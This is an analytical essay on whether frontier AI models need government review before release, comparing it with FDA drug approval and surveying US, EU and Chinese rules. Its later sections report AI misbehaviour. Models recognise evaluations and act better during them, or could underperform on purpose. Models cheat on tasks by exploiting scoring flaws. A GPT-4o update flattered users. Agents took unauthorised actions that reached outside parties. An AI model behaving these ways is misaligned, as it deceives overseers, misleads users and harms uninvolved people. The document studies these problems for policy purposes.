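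A short suspension can make sense when a serious hazard may exist and checking takes days, but this one was badly targeted. Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model, and the letter's terms would have let an American criminal keep using Fable. The letter also did not state a problem for Anthropic to address, whereas the FDA's letter on a clinical hold lists what the company must fix.

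There was also no agreed way to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure, judging by Anthropic's own evidence.

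### Was this licensing in disguise?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and thought it worse in some ways than an open one. Congress can oversee an agency like the FDA, which must give technical reasons that companies and courts can challenge. Anthropic, by contrast, had to negotiate in private over an unpublished standard.

The government said that the order was voluntary and that it had responded to a specific security problem. But Lutnick's announcement gave the critics some support. He wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although the government had said in the June order that it would not require approval.

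OpenAI had a similar experience, though it received a request from the government rather than an order. In late June, it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners approved by the administration. It said publicly that it didn't believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". Within the same month, two of the leading American developers therefore had to satisfy officials before wide release, although no law required it.

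Cato also argued that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. Anthropic had taken part in the tests, so the Fable case isn't evidence for that claim. It does show that taking part gave Anthropic no protection, and a developer could reasonably conclude that the tests aren't worth much to it. The holder of a licence at least knows that it may sell the product.

In its June statement, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

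### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties. They must publish and follow a frontier safety framework. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk and describes any part outside evaluators played.

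SB 53 doesn't specify which tests a developer must run or what result is good enough, and officials don't review the report before the model is released. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Large developers must also regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, but they don't have to send it before their staff start using a model.

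SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, so the law is hard to enforce when that framework is vague. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It said it was confident that it had complied. No public penalty appears to have followed.

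A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The attorney general can therefore punish a developer for violating its framework, but not for weakening it.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the prohibition, follows California's approach, and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California's SB 53 normally allows 15 days.

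The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, the first state measure to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). In early June, lawyers at DLA Piper expected the governor to sign it soon (*Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). An annual audit can reveal that a company hasn't done what it promised, but it isn't tied to any release, so a developer that brings out a model every two months could release five between audits.

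Federal law may still override all three. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill two House members published in June 2026, would suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years. In exchange, it would require large developers to hire CAISI-licensed auditors to examine them twice a year.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", those powerful enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. These duties have applied to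 new models since August 2025.

Companies may sign a code of practice to show that they comply, and the code sets out the detailed requirements. A signatory must send the Commission's AI Office a safety report by the time it places the model on the market. The report explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable and gives its evidence. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report at launch and the full one up to 15 working days later.

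OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still meet the Act's duties, but it can choose how to show that it does.

The AI Office receives the report but doesn't have to approve it, so a company can launch a model the same day it submits several hundred pages. The Commission's enforcement powers, which began on 2 August 2026, give officials stronger tools if they later find the evidence inadequate. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, 3% is $1.2 billion, far more than any American state could collect for one violation.

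Recalls work less well for AI than for most products. A developer can switch off a model that it runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did with Fable, but it can't retrieve one whose weights people have downloaded. A government power that is in practice used after launch may therefore come too late for openly published models.

The Act also generally leaves out models that a company uses only for internal processes. The code requires signatories to manage risk throughout a model's life, but the report is not due until the model reaches the market.

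### China

Under interim measures in force since August 2023, China requires providers of public AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, this covers nearly all public chatbots. The provider submits the results to the administration's provincial office, which reviews them before the national office does, and the process often takes months. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that officials also ask the models questions.

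The tests have pass marks, which American and European rules lack. A February 2024 technical document set out the main ones, and the national standard that replaced it in November 2025 is broadly similar.

| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
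| The model's answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The provider must draw the questions from larger banks that cover 31 listed risks and include at least 2,000 questions for testing answers. The last line of the table guards against providers passing easily by building a model that refuses everything sensitive. The 2024 document included questions about China's political system and history among those a model should be able to answer.

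These tests cover different risks from American pre-release evaluations. The listed risks begin with content that undermines state power or "core socialist values", then include discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of other people's rights. A model could pass easily and still be very good at breaking into computers. The pass marks would also be too low for the worst dangers. A 90% mark allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, which may be tolerable for rude or biased replies but not for instructions on making a pathogen.

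However, the Chinese system is the most complete gate described here. It specifies which exposure is restricted, what evidence is required and who judges it, and an unfiled service can't legally open to the public. Companies have still released models in large numbers. The authorities had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. The measures exempt research and internal use, so a developer's staff can use a model before anyone has assessed it. They also don't clearly cover a company that publishes a model's weights for others to run, which many Chinese developers do.

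### Two bills for compulsory review

Two bills in Congress would make federal testing compulsory. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced one of them, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and put the Department of Energy in charge of testing because of its experience with supercomputers and national security. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that didn't comply could not deploy its model, even by releasing it for free, and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

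The bill's ban on deployment would not stop a developer from releasing a model that tested badly, as long as the developer took part in the testing and supplied what the department asked for. The bill sets no score that a model must reach. The department would send the developer a report on bad results, but the results would serve mainly to inform Congress. Within 360 days of the law's passage, the department would have to propose a permanent system, possibly with licences. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

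The penalty would probably not hurt the largest companies if courts imposed only the minimum of $1 million a day, although Biometric Update wrote that it was high enough to do so. A full year of fines would come to $365 million, and investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in mid-2026. A developer that expected a new model to bring in several times the fine might treat it as a cost of doing business.

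The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, comes closer to the drug system. Before releasing a covered model for the first time or after a substantial change, a developer would have to give the NSA access to the model and information on its training, safety tests and planned release. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for the review and could take 30 more. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, a developer could generally release the model only if it carried out the NSA's recommendations.

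If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, much as a company can proceed with an IND. That default is fairly safe at the FDA, whose staff must review every filing in time. The NSA would have to find people who understand both AI models and biological weapons, and until it did, some models might reach the public because the deadline passed before anyone had finished testing them. But the default gives the agency a reason to hire quickly, and it stops officials from blocking a model by not replying.

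Gottheimer had announced the bill in September. He said it wasn't about "stopping AI or stifling innovation", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The current Congress is very unlikely to pass either bill before it ends in early January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

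Other proposals would let the government intervene in an emergency. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, described a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The FRONTIER Act, also introduced in July 2026, would require licensed private auditors to report any imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model, even during development. But Sexton pointed out that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before each release whether to block the model. A model would be released if the auditors noticed no such risk.

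### Should review be compulsory?

Mike Sexton, writing for the centre-left think tank Third Way in August 2026, argued for compulsory review. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, which favours light regulation of technology, had argued against it a few months earlier, before the Fable suspension. They agree that some models pose real cybersecurity risks and that CAISI needs more money. Sexton wants CAISI to receive at least $100 million a year.

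Sexton and Castro disagree about what kind of product a model is. Sexton compares it to cars, medicines and nuclear technology, which American regulators control before they reach the public. Castro thinks it is closer to software or publishing, and American law has long rejected government approval before publication. This legal objection is serious. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the source code of encryption software is protected speech, although it left open whether national security could justify controls on exporting it. But a model that breaks into computers without human guidance differs from a book on hacking because the model carries out the attack itself. A law limited to such abilities would stand a better chance in court than one that covered whatever a model might write.

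Castro also warned about delay, noting that models appear every few months while American safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. Sexton conceded that the FDA can take years, or even decades where the rules are too strict, and he wants any decision to block a model to be time-limited and reversible. The American AI Security Act would cap the review at 60 days. That wait would set back a company racing its rivals, but by much less than Castro's comparison implies, and no developer would lose its place if all had to wait. The 60-day limit is also more than three times the 18 days that SecureBio had to test versions of GPT-6.2 Astra.

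Castro predicted that once release required permission, technical decisions would become political and companies would compete for officials' favour. The Fable case supports his warning but weakens the case for his remedy. The United States had no pre-approval law in June 2026, yet officials took a model off the market and never published their reasons. Sexton asked whether they would have treated a similar report about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same way, given the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. A statute could at least require written reasons and allow an appeal but, as Sexton acknowledged, it would also give a hostile administration regular opportunities to interfere. He suggested that private auditors might avoid this problem, though the developers would be paying them.

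Castro's best argument is that American review can't stop a foreign developer from publishing a capable model that anyone can download. In Anthropic's own tests, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws as Fable. Blocking an American model therefore keeps a dangerous ability from criminals only until someone else releases a model that has it.

The value of a review before release depends on how far the American model is ahead of foreign ones. If a foreign equivalent is already available, the review delays useful work and protects nobody. If the lead is six months, defenders can use the time to repair the flaws the model has found, which was the aim of Project Glasswing. A reviewer would need to estimate the lead for each model, which neither bill clearly requires.

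## What AI evaluations can show before release, compared with drug safety studies

A law could let officials block dangerous AI models, but officials would still need tests that distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. Toxicologists have had decades to refine the studies that drug regulators rely on, and those studies still miss many harms. Evaluations of frontier models are only a few years old, and developers keep changing the models being tested.

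### Carpenter and Ezell on an FDA for AI

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of the FDA, examines with Carson Ezell whether the drug approval system could work for AI. They define approval regulation as the power to make a company test its product, combined with the power to decide from the results whether the company may go further. Drug companies test to the regulator's standard because they can't proceed otherwise. They also want a good reputation with the FDA, since they earn most from their newest drugs and will soon need permission for the next one.

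Requiring safety evidence before first human exposure works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product, knows which companies make it, and can see when they test it. Tests exist for most of the harms a drug is likely to do, and doctors and insurers make it hard to sell an unapproved drug widely. Carpenter and Ezell doubted that frontier AI met these conditions in 2024, although they thought it might later.

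One difficulty is defining the product. A drug is a particular molecule, whereas a law on AI has to specify which models it covers. In a preliminary draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) pointed out that reviewers may overlook a dangerous model if the definition is so broad that they have too many to check, and that a definition that is too narrow may exclude the dangerous model.

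Other companies can also alter a model after its release. Further training on new data (fine-tuning) can add abilities or remove safeguards, and software built around a model can let it carry out longer tasks. It isn't clear which of these changes create a new product that needs its own approval. If every company runs its own altered version, an incident with one version also reveals less about the others, whereas the FDA can combine the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same substance.

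The harms themselves are also deeply uncertain. Doctors know that drugs often damage the liver, how to detect the damage and what usually follows. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the worst harms from AI, and the list of possible harms may itself be incomplete. Carpenter illustrated the problem with a simple model from insurance, in which the total harm over a period is the sum of the costs of each event:

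total harm = *Y*₁ + *Y*₂ + … + *Y*ₙ

Here *n* is the number of harmful events and each *Y* is the cost of one event. An insurer can use past storms to estimate how often hurricanes strike and how much they cost. No AI system has seized control of a power grid, so insurers have no past cases from which to estimate either quantity for that kind of event. The simple test for whether waiting is worthwhile requires the same missing numbers.

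Carpenter suggested "speculative pathology", in which people and AI systems work through detailed scenarios of disasters that have not happened yet, as armies do in war games. He didn't think that imagining the end of the world should automatically justify the strictest possible rule. The exercise is meant to counter the habit of treating the worst event so far as the worst that could happen. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, is prone to the same error because testers mostly try what they can already imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compared red-teaming to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

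AI risks can also spread in ways that most drug risks can't. A failed drug usually stays with the company that developed it, but thieves can copy a model's weights, and a rival can build something similar. Many products may run on one model and share its flaws. A country with weak rules could therefore endanger people elsewhere, so Carpenter and Ezell thought common international rules would matter more for AI than for drugs. They also asked whether developers should need approval for some pre-release activities, such as a large training run.

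They left open the possibility that approval could work, but suggested that governments could start with lighter rules, such as registration, disclosure and incident reporting, which would help governments learn which risks testers can measure. The FDA's powers also grew in stages. Unreported training runs may also be easier to detect than they seem, because frontier training uses so much computing power that the companies supplying it could notice.

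Carpenter raised the possibility of using surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for the outcome people care about. The FDA often approves cancer drugs because they shrink tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. An AI regulator might similarly use how often testers can bypass a model's safeguards. But a surrogate is useful only if it tracks the real outcome, and there aren't enough cases of catastrophic misuse to check whether it does.

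Carpenter and Ezell acknowledged that learning step by step is risky because the first severe accident may be hard to recover from. *Certified Safe* (2024) supports approval regulation more firmly, but it too recommends several preparatory measures before a government applies such regulation to frontier models.

### The model or the product built on it

Two institutes that studied the FDA disagreed about where approval would work best. The AI Now Institute thought the FDA's methods suited finished applications, because testers can check whether a product does a particular job safely. The FDA already does this for medicine, and had approved more than 800 medical devices with AI by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe*. AI Now doubted that anyone could list in advance the possible harms of the general model underlying an application. For such models, it thought a better guide might be how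 financial regulators handle risks to the whole banking system, and it asked at a minimum for clear documentation of the model and its training data.

The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 20 experts and compared AI models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. It wanted the main approval gate to be at the model itself, because risks start to multiply there. Under its proposal, some high-risk applications would need a second approval. The Institute acknowledged that the FDA mostly judges products in narrow uses and that the agency's methods might miss a general model's unexpected abilities.

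Both institutes therefore saw the same gap in the tests. AI Now's solution of approving applications fits a hospital buying software to read scans, but it would do little about a criminal who uses the model directly to break into computers. That danger requires a gate on the model itself, even though the evidence there is weaker.

AI Now also drew attention to benefits. The FDA weighs a drug's harms against proof that it works, while AI policy has focused on harms. A reviewer who doesn't know how much good a model does can't judge how much risk to accept. In medicine, regulators make this comparison mainly when deciding whether a drug can be sold.

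### Approval and free speech

To support his objection that AI models resemble publishing, Castro cited former American national security officials, who must submit their books for review before publication. Even this narrow requirement has led to years of disputes over delays. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the text AI models generate. He based this on people's right to receive information from any source and on companies' right to make editorial choices, which in his view include choosing a model's training data and safeguards.

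American courts have not settled how far this protection goes. If it applies, a licensing law would probably need clear standards, quick decisions and prompt access to a court. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required similar safeguards of a state film censorship board and put the burden of proof on the board.

That last condition conflicts with the drug system, in which the company must show that its product is safe enough. The side with the burden of proof usually loses when the evidence is poor, so an FDA for AI would tend to block models whose risks nobody understood, while a court applying the rule for film censors would tend to allow them. The AI Now Institute suggested that a gate on sale might be safer in court than one on marketing, which is itself a form of speech.

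Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warned in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that lighter rules requiring AI companies to disclose information may also violate the First Amendment. If courts agreed, governments would lose some of the information that Carpenter and Ezell wanted them to learn from before they tried requiring approval.

### A molecule and a model

Drug testing and AI model testing also differ in what testers examine, how they limit exposure and how they can stop it.

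| | New drug | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| What the early tests examine | The drug's effects in animals and cells | The model itself, mostly in artificial tasks |
| Changes after testing | The molecule stays the same | The developer may update the model, and others may alter it |
| How to limit exposure | A measured dose | Limits on users, tools and permitted requests |
| First exposure outside the developer | A few volunteers | A few partners, or millions of users |
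| How to stop | Give no more doses | Switch off a hosted model; nobody can recall published weights |

AI testers have a large advantage over drug testers because they can examine the actual product, without having to guess how a result in rats applies to people, and can repeat a test thousands of times. But the results strictly apply only to the version they tested. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, noted that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch. If a company changed a drug's molecule five times, it would have to repeat much of the safety work each time.

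AI developers also have no good equivalent of a dose. A drug company can set the first human dose by converting the highest harmless animal dose to its human equivalent and dividing by ten. An AI developer can limit who uses a model and for what, but having fewer users doesn't reduce what each of them can do with it. The closest thing to a dose may be the computing power a model can spend on a task, because models often do better with more time and attempts. If testers allow too little, they may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless, just as a toxicologist might misjudge a drug after giving rats too small a dose.

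The biggest difference is the number of people exposed. In the spring of 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If an update seriously harmed one user in 100,000, it would harm 5,000 of them. If the developer first tried the update on 10,000 users, there would be about a 90% chance of seeing no cases. A gradual release would reveal the problem after fewer injuries if somebody was looking for it and the harm appeared quickly.

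Stopping a hosted model can be easier than stopping a drug, since a dose remains in the body until it wears off. But nobody can recall published weights, so a developer should have stronger safety evidence before publishing them than before offering the same model through its own service.

Monitoring after release can't yet make up for weak evidence beforehand. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, reviewed monitoring of AI systems in use and found repeated calls for more guidance, including on field studies and incident monitoring. The drug system also has gaps here. A study of drugs approved in 2008, cited by Carpenter and Ezell, found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

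### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon found that the model praised almost any idea they gave it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that the model had supported delusions. OpenAI announced on 29 April that it had withdrawn the update.

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways, according to its *Expanding on sycophancy*, published on 2 May. Offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to prepared questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version while others kept the old one, and those who tried it seemed to like it. Expert testers also talked with the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported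 sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree.

OpenAI staff had discussed this risk in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured it. The company relied on good test scores despite a few testers' unease, which it later called the wrong decision.

A larger A/B test might not have helped. People often enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic model may score better on a test of whether users like it. The training had a similar flaw, according to *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' feedback, which probably encouraged the flattery, and the update's changes together weakened the main signal guiding the model's behaviour. The only warning came from the experts' impressions, and OpenAI had no rule for how much weight to give them. The monkeys that received TGN1412 had also shown one weak sign of trouble.

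Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when its scores were good. It also planned an "alpha" phase, in which some users would try a model early and report on it. The new tests should catch sycophancy if it returns. The alpha phase may be more useful for finding faults nobody has thought of, though volunteers who enjoy flattery could miss sycophancy again.

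AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argued that certifying a model as safe would give at most a false sense of security, because even developers can't predict or eliminate its errors. The GPT-4o case supports this warning about certificates, but it is a poor argument against testing, because OpenAI could have measured sycophancy before release, as it did afterwards.

### Models that recognise a test

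A drug has the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy, but a model may recognise an evaluation and behave better during it. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI examined this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against deception before acting. They looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding important information, in 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks. In o3 the rate fell from 13% to 0.4%.

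That looked like a large improvement, but the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The models took fewer covert actions when the researchers edited this reasoning to include awareness of a test, and more when they removed that awareness. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

The problem has grown worse with later models. In February 2026, Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.6 described Apollo's attempt to test an early version. The model's output mentioned being in an evaluation so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without much more work. GPT-6.2 Astra showed the same trend.

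A model that misbehaves even when it recognises a test may well misbehave elsewhere, so a bad result is still informative. A good result is weaker evidence than it used to be, because the model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test. Tests of ability are less affected, since a model that writes a working attack has shown that it can, but a model could still hide an ability by deliberately doing badly.

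AI testers have to keep the model being tested from recognising the test, whereas drug trials use placebos to keep volunteers from knowing whether they received the drug. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, for example by basing them on real conversations. They can also interfere with the internal activity that occurs when a model recognises a test. When Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

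### One model, 11 hours or 270

Estimates of a model's abilities can also depend heavily on how testers treat cheating, which is when a model exploits a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing the work as intended. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need.

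METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 ranged from about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure to more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider the figures robust.

Evaluators can count a model's cheating on a task as a failure or a success, and neither method is clearly right. Counting every cheat as a failure may underestimate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly, while counting cheats as successes credits it with work it never did. Cheating is also a finding about the model's behaviour, which a single score for ability doesn't show.

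Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the threshold by one method and far above it by the other, and its developer would have a reason to prefer the first. A well-run drug trial defines its main outcome before it starts, so that nobody can choose the definition after seeing the results. Regulators using an AI threshold would likewise need to decide before testing how to count cheating. Even then, the estimate might be too uncertain to base a release decision on, because METR's tasks are too short to measure very long horizons well.

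### A biology trial overtaken by newer models

The best way to find out whether a model helps people do something dangerous is to give it to some people, withhold it from others and compare the results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models or with only the internet. They attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence.

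Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) finished the core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For instance, 69% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, although chance could explain that difference. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from moderately less likely to more than 2.5 times as likely. The trial therefore found no large benefit from the models of mid-2025, but it could not rule out a worrying one.

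This is much better evidence than a written test of the model, because models often score well on biology questions, and answering those doesn't require the practical skill of keeping cells alive. But the trial ran from June to August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026, after OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all released stronger models.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* points out that AI models often come and go in 10 to 15 months, while a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop. If a developer had to wait for a trial like this one, which took about eight months from start to publication, the model could be more than halfway through its commercial life before anyone outside the company used it. A developer that relied on the previous model's trial instead would be assuming that the new model was no more helpful, which is what a reviewer needs to find out. Moderna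 could use safety data from earlier vaccines because those vaccines used the same fat particles. But a new AI model is usually meant to be more capable than the last, so a reassuring result for the old model is weak evidence about the new one.

Regular trials could still help researchers learn which quicker tests predict what people achieve in a laboratory, if they compared the results of both on the same models. Those tests could then serve as the surrogate endpoints that Carpenter had in mind. Researchers would need to recheck the tests as models changed, and one trial with nine complete successes provides too little data to begin this comparison.

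### When the test is the first exposure

In 2026 some evaluations harmed outside parties when AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) reached systems that were not part of the test. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by an executive at a security company, counted about 30 unauthorised actions that agents took during training or evaluation and that four developers disclosed between July and October. About half reached an outside party. The people affected had not agreed to take part in a test and usually didn't know that one was running.

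Evaluating an AI system can expose people to its risks before release, whereas animal studies of a drug hardly ever expose people to the drug. A closer comparison is a laboratory that works with a dangerous virus, where staff must have containment in place before the experiment begins. A rule that applies only at release would allow exposure while the developer was still collecting the evidence meant to justify it.

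On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance on AI agent incidents, with ten practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting them. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance covers agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take and that break the operator's limits or controls. It also covers near misses. It excludes cases where an attacker tricks an agent with hidden instructions, because it treats the agent's action as instructed.

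The guidance recommends a risk assessment before each training run or evaluation, though one assessment can cover several runs. Developers should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the test setup, so they should restrict network access and be able to shut an agent down quickly. After an incident, the developer should not restart until it has checked its containment, for example by replaying the agent's actions to see whether the new controls would have caught them. It should also tell the people whose systems were affected, even if those systems were not the agent's final target.

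This resembles a gate on testing, but the developer's own leadership decides whether the risk is acceptable, and nothing happens to a company that ignores the advice. According to the TechRadar article, the guidance was written for organisations that train or test agents and offers little to their victims. The article cited one developer that took 84 days to notify an affected government. ExecutiveGov reported that the practices drew partly on the federal testing centre's experience of secure testing. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST also plans to update its general guidance on responding to computer incidents, and may add a part on harm from AI systems that nobody has attacked.
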